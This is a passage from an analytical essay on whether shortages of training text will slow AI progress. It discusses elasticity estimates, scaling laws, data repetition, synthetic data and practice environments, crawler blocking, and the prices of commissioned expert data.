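The formula assumes that developers pay as much for data as it contributes. They pay nothing for most pre-training text, so its share of spending would stay near zero no matter how much models depended on it. Spending would reveal a shortage only once developers had to buy text they used to copy for free. Licence fees are also a poor signal, because developers may be paying part of each fee to avoid a lawsuit.

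Some spending on data shows up as spending on computing. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with about 10% going to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, synthetic data generation and other work. A developer that switched from buying text to generating its own would report a smaller share of spending on data just as data was becoming more expensive to obtain. Epoch AI found that final runs were also a minority of research computing spending at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, but neither figure separates out the cost of generating data.

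Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is one of the few developers whose spending on both computing and data is public. Nuefunnel's *The Numbers OpenAI Won't Show You*, a blogger's reading of the company's share prospectus, puts computing at 17% of research and development costs in 2022 and 72% in the first half of 2025, when data annotation was 6–7%. Jiemian's *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong* also reports that over 70% of the nearly 1.6 billion yuan spent on research and development in that half-year went on computing services. Zhipu was therefore spending about a tenth as much on annotation as on computing. If annotation was also 6–7% of costs in 2022, which the blogger doesn't say, the ratio of annotation to computing spending fell by three-quarters. That would fit an elasticity above 1, but it would equally fit a young company that had only just started renting chips on a large scale.

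Economists usually estimate an elasticity of substitution by comparing how companies change their mix of inputs when relative prices change. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated it for computing power and researchers' labour at AI companies. One version of the model gave 2.58, meaning that the two replace each other easily. Another version, which looked at experiments close to the size of the largest models, gave −0.10, which is effectively zero. Nobody has done the same for data because, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out, the company-level figures are not public. Even with those figures, the estimate could depend just as heavily on how the model is set up.

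A more theoretical approach starts from scaling laws, the curves that describe how a model's errors fall as its inputs grow. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a law in which the avoidable part of a model's error is the sum of two terms:

avoidable error = A ÷ C^φ + B ÷ D^φ

Unlimited computing power would remove the first term but leave B ÷ D^φ, so a fixed amount of data limits quality. The formula can be rewritten as a constant-elasticity function, with ρ equal to −φ and an elasticity of 1 ÷ (1 + φ). If φ is between 0.3 and 0.5, the range that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report for the effect of data, the elasticity is between 0.67 and 0.77. Doubling computing power would then raise the ratio of data spending to compute spending by 23–41%. These figures don't depend on the dollar cost of an error, because the elasticity depends only on which combinations of data and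 computing power produce equally good models.

The best theoretical reason to expect data to become a bottleneck rests on a simplified scaling law with constant elasticity. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) fits a scaling law with three inputs (data, training steps and model size) and finds that it clearly departs from this form, so the elasticity might change as data gets scarcer. In a simplified model by Villalobos and colleagues, developers stuck at 300 trillion tokens could keep improving performance by building larger models, with gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computing power before they level off. Computing power would therefore replace data fairly well for some years and then hardly at all.

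### What can replace new text

These curves all describe one way of training, but developers can change how they train or find data elsewhere, and the results from 2025 and 2026 are mostly encouraging.

#### Repeating data

After a 2023 experiment, many developers treated four passes over the same text as a practical limit. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 2,000 training runs at Apple, found that the limit is much higher when only part of the data is scarce. A model trained on a small amount of German text mixed with plentiful English could usefully see the German 15 to 20 times. The fresh English seemed to stop the model from memorising the German.

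Repeats are still worth less than new text. Sedova and colleagues value r passes over a dataset of D tokens at:

D × [1 + k × (1 − e^(−(r − 1) ÷ k))]

The constant k sets how quickly repetition stops helping. If k were 5 (an invented value), 4 passes would be worth 3.3 fresh datasets and 20 passes would be worth 5.9.

They also found that a developer short of excellent text gets better results by using slightly worse text than by repeating the best text more often. Models whose scarce data came from the top 1% of a web corpus had clearly larger errors than models that used the next 9% instead.

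These results are encouraging for developers who are short of medical papers or Swahili text. They are less useful if ordinary web text runs short, because the method needs plenty of fresh data to mix with the scarce data. The models tested also had under a billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones. The forecast of 300 trillion tokens already counts some repetition, so adding the whole gain to it would count some of the benefit twice.

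#### Spending more computing on the same data

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested how much more computing power could improve models trained on a fixed dataset. The researchers repeated the data, made the models larger, used techniques that discourage memorising, and combined the predictions of a group of separately trained models. They estimated that, at its limit, this approach would need 5.17 times less data than the standard method to perform equally well. A single model an eighth of the group's size, trained to imitate the group, kept 83% of the benefit of combining predictions.

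This is direct evidence that computing power can replace data, but the dataset had only 200 million tokens, about 1/160,000 of what DeepSeek used. According to the researchers' scaling curves, the gain would persist with more data. If a fivefold saving held at full scale, it would postpone the exhaustion of data by a little under two years at the forecast's growth rate.

#### More efficient algorithms

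Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given model quality by a factor of about 2.5 a year. They could not determine how much of this came from models learning more from each word. If a quarter of the improvement, measured in logarithms, was due to such learning, developers would need about a fifth less text each year for the same result. That would offset only part of the growth in demand.

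#### Synthetic data and practice

When Villalobos and colleagues revised their forecast, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year, so the quantity of synthetic data was clearly not an obstacle. The evidence on its quality was mixed. Models trained repeatedly on their own output tended to become repetitive and unrealistic, but synthetic data worked in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check whether an answer is right.

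Since then, developers have put most of their effort into those checkable areas, where models learn in practice environments. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter published by Epoch AI, call these environments central to how the leading laboratories train their models. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, attribute the major recent gains in ability to the computing power developers spend on this practice. Their best example is OpenAI, which they say built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, GPT-4o. If so, OpenAI made 18 months of progress without a larger body of pre-training text.

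Practice turns computing power into something like data, since a model can make a huge number of attempts in one environment. But somebody has to build the environment and write the checks that score the attempts, so tasks with reliable scoring become the scarce input.

#### Text outside the public web

The whole web, including private platforms and messages, may hold about 3,100 trillion tokens. Using all of it would gravely violate people's privacy and, Villalobos and colleagues estimate, would delay running out of training data by only about a year and a half. They estimate that the world's online images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and its online video to about 1,350 trillion, which they consider too little to prevent a shortage.

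Developers could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and they doubt it would be an economical way to get general text for pre-training.

#### Websites closing to crawlers

Access to web data is shrinking while developers look for more of it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas write that sites' restrictions on crawling have made data effectively excludable. Recent measurements are hard to find. Siliconeposh's *The Data Wall*, an anonymous web page updated in June 2026, relays figures from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. According to the page, growth in AI crawling fell from 32% in April 2025 to 4% in July 2025 as more publishers blocked it, though crawling was still growing. These figures need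 checking because the page misreports Epoch AI's forecast.

Blocking has a limited effect on the exhaustion date. If half the usable text disappeared, the date would come about nine months sooner at the forecast's growth rate, or two years sooner at the slower recent rate. Data rules that remove hazardous text would take out much less than half. Blocking has a greater effect where the blocked sites hold most of the text on a subject, as some medical publishers do. Developers keep the copies they already have, so blocking mainly limits access to new text and access by new developers.

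Blocking AI developers' access to text can create a price for it even when it is not scarce. If every newspaper closed its site to them, developers would pay more for news even though as much of it existed as before. A forecaster who saw only the higher payments could mistake restricted access for a shortage.

### Commissioned data as a test

Commissioned data has actual prices, and developers now spend billions of dollars a year on it. Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $450 million in Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's 2025 figures to more than four times that by June 2026, faster than most developers' spending on computing grew. But a single supplier can grow by taking business from its rivals, and Surge AI's reported revenue was roughly flat between 2024 and mid-2025.

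Suppose total spending really is rising quickly. This could mean that data is scarce and developers are paying more for the same thing. It could also mean that they have found a new use for it that pays well, as companies did when they started buying computers. Spending alone can't distinguish the two, as this invented example shows:

| | Last year | Experts become scarce | A new use pays well | Tasks get harder |
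|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks bought | 100,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Expert hours per task | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Price per hour | $100 | $400 | $100 | $100 |
| Total spending | $10 million | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Test points gained per $1 million | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.125 |

Spending quadruples in all three cases. The hourly price shows which one is a shortage of experts, as long as it compares the same kind of expert doing the same kind of work. If developers switch from paying students to paying lawyers, the average rate rises even though neither group has become more expensive. Statisticians avoid this problem by tracking the price of a fixed basket, such as an hour of a lawyer with five years' experience writing answers that pass a set check.

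Returns per dollar distinguish a new use for data from harder tasks. As models improve, experts may need longer to think of a question that a model gets wrong, in which case each dollar buys less improvement even if wages stay flat. For a forecast, this is as worrying as a shortage of experts, because both raise the cost of progress.

The available evidence points slightly more to a profitable new use for data than to a shortage. Developers adopted practice environments because the environments worked, and people can make more of them, whereas the supply of text from 2015 is fixed. The advertised rates for lawyers and doctors are high, but no one has published data that tracks rates for the same work over time. Mercor expects to keep a larger share of what its customers pay, which would push prices up even if experts were not scarce.

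### The statistics a forecaster would want

Epoch AI's public databases cover over 3,200 AI models, with their computing power and dataset sizes where known. They also cover chip sales, data centres and AI companies' revenue, but not the prices paid for data. Our World in Data republishes the figures on models.

| Statistic | Available? |
|---|---|
| Computing power of training runs | Yes, partly as estimates |
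| Dataset sizes | Yes for many open models, seldom for the leading companies |
| Stock of usable public text | Estimates from 2022 and 2024 |
| Share of websites closed to AI crawlers | Scattered measurements |
| Spending on data, by developer | A few disclosures, such as Zhipu's |
| Price of the same data over time | No |
| Computing power spent on generating data | No |
| Improvement per dollar of data | Only inside the companies |

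National statistics are too broad to track what AI developers pay for data. In *Data, Intangible Capital, and Productivity*, Corrado, Haskel and colleagues (2024) estimated investment in data by industry for nine European countries and concluded that about half of all intangible capital is essentially data. AI developers are a small part of any of those industries, so a sharp rise in what they pay would barely change the totals.

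The most useful additions would be the price series and developers' spending on data. Regulators could collect the spending figures confidentially and publish only the total, alongside total spending on computing. A few years of both totals would allow a rough version of the share test, at least for the data that developers buy.

### Who expects data to slow AI

Elon Musk claimed that AI companies had used up human-written data in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Almost all other estimates put the date later, and the dataset sizes disclosed since then don't support his claim. Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on Epoch AI's forecast, compared the situation to a gold rush and told PBS (2024) that the field might struggle to keep up its pace once it had used up human writing. He has since left Epoch AI to co-lead Mechanize, a start-up that builds virtual work environments and training data. In a commentary on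 Stanford University's annual AI Index, Data Stewards warned that the AI boom may be "running on finite fuel".

Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to overcome the shortage because they think scarcer text will attract investment in synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient training, and that some of these efforts will succeed. In 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall progress. Kourabi and Patel see practice as the main source of gains, and Transformer describes the slowdown in pre-training as a pause.

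So far the optimists have been right. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training, while the largest disclosed datasets have grown slowly. This shows that developers had other ways to improve their models, but it doesn't prove that text was plentiful, since developers who were short of text would also have turned to other methods.

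Future spending on data depends on how much practice in one area improves a model in others. Villalobos and colleagues were unsure whether the success of synthetic data in mathematics and programming would carry over to work that is harder to check. If practice in one area helps enough in others, developers need environments for only a limited range of skills, and data spending should fall relative to computing. If it doesn't, they need separate environments for each kind of work. At a hypothetical $50 million for each of 1,000 occupations, those environments would cost $50 billion, more than Anthropic would spend on computing in a year at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.
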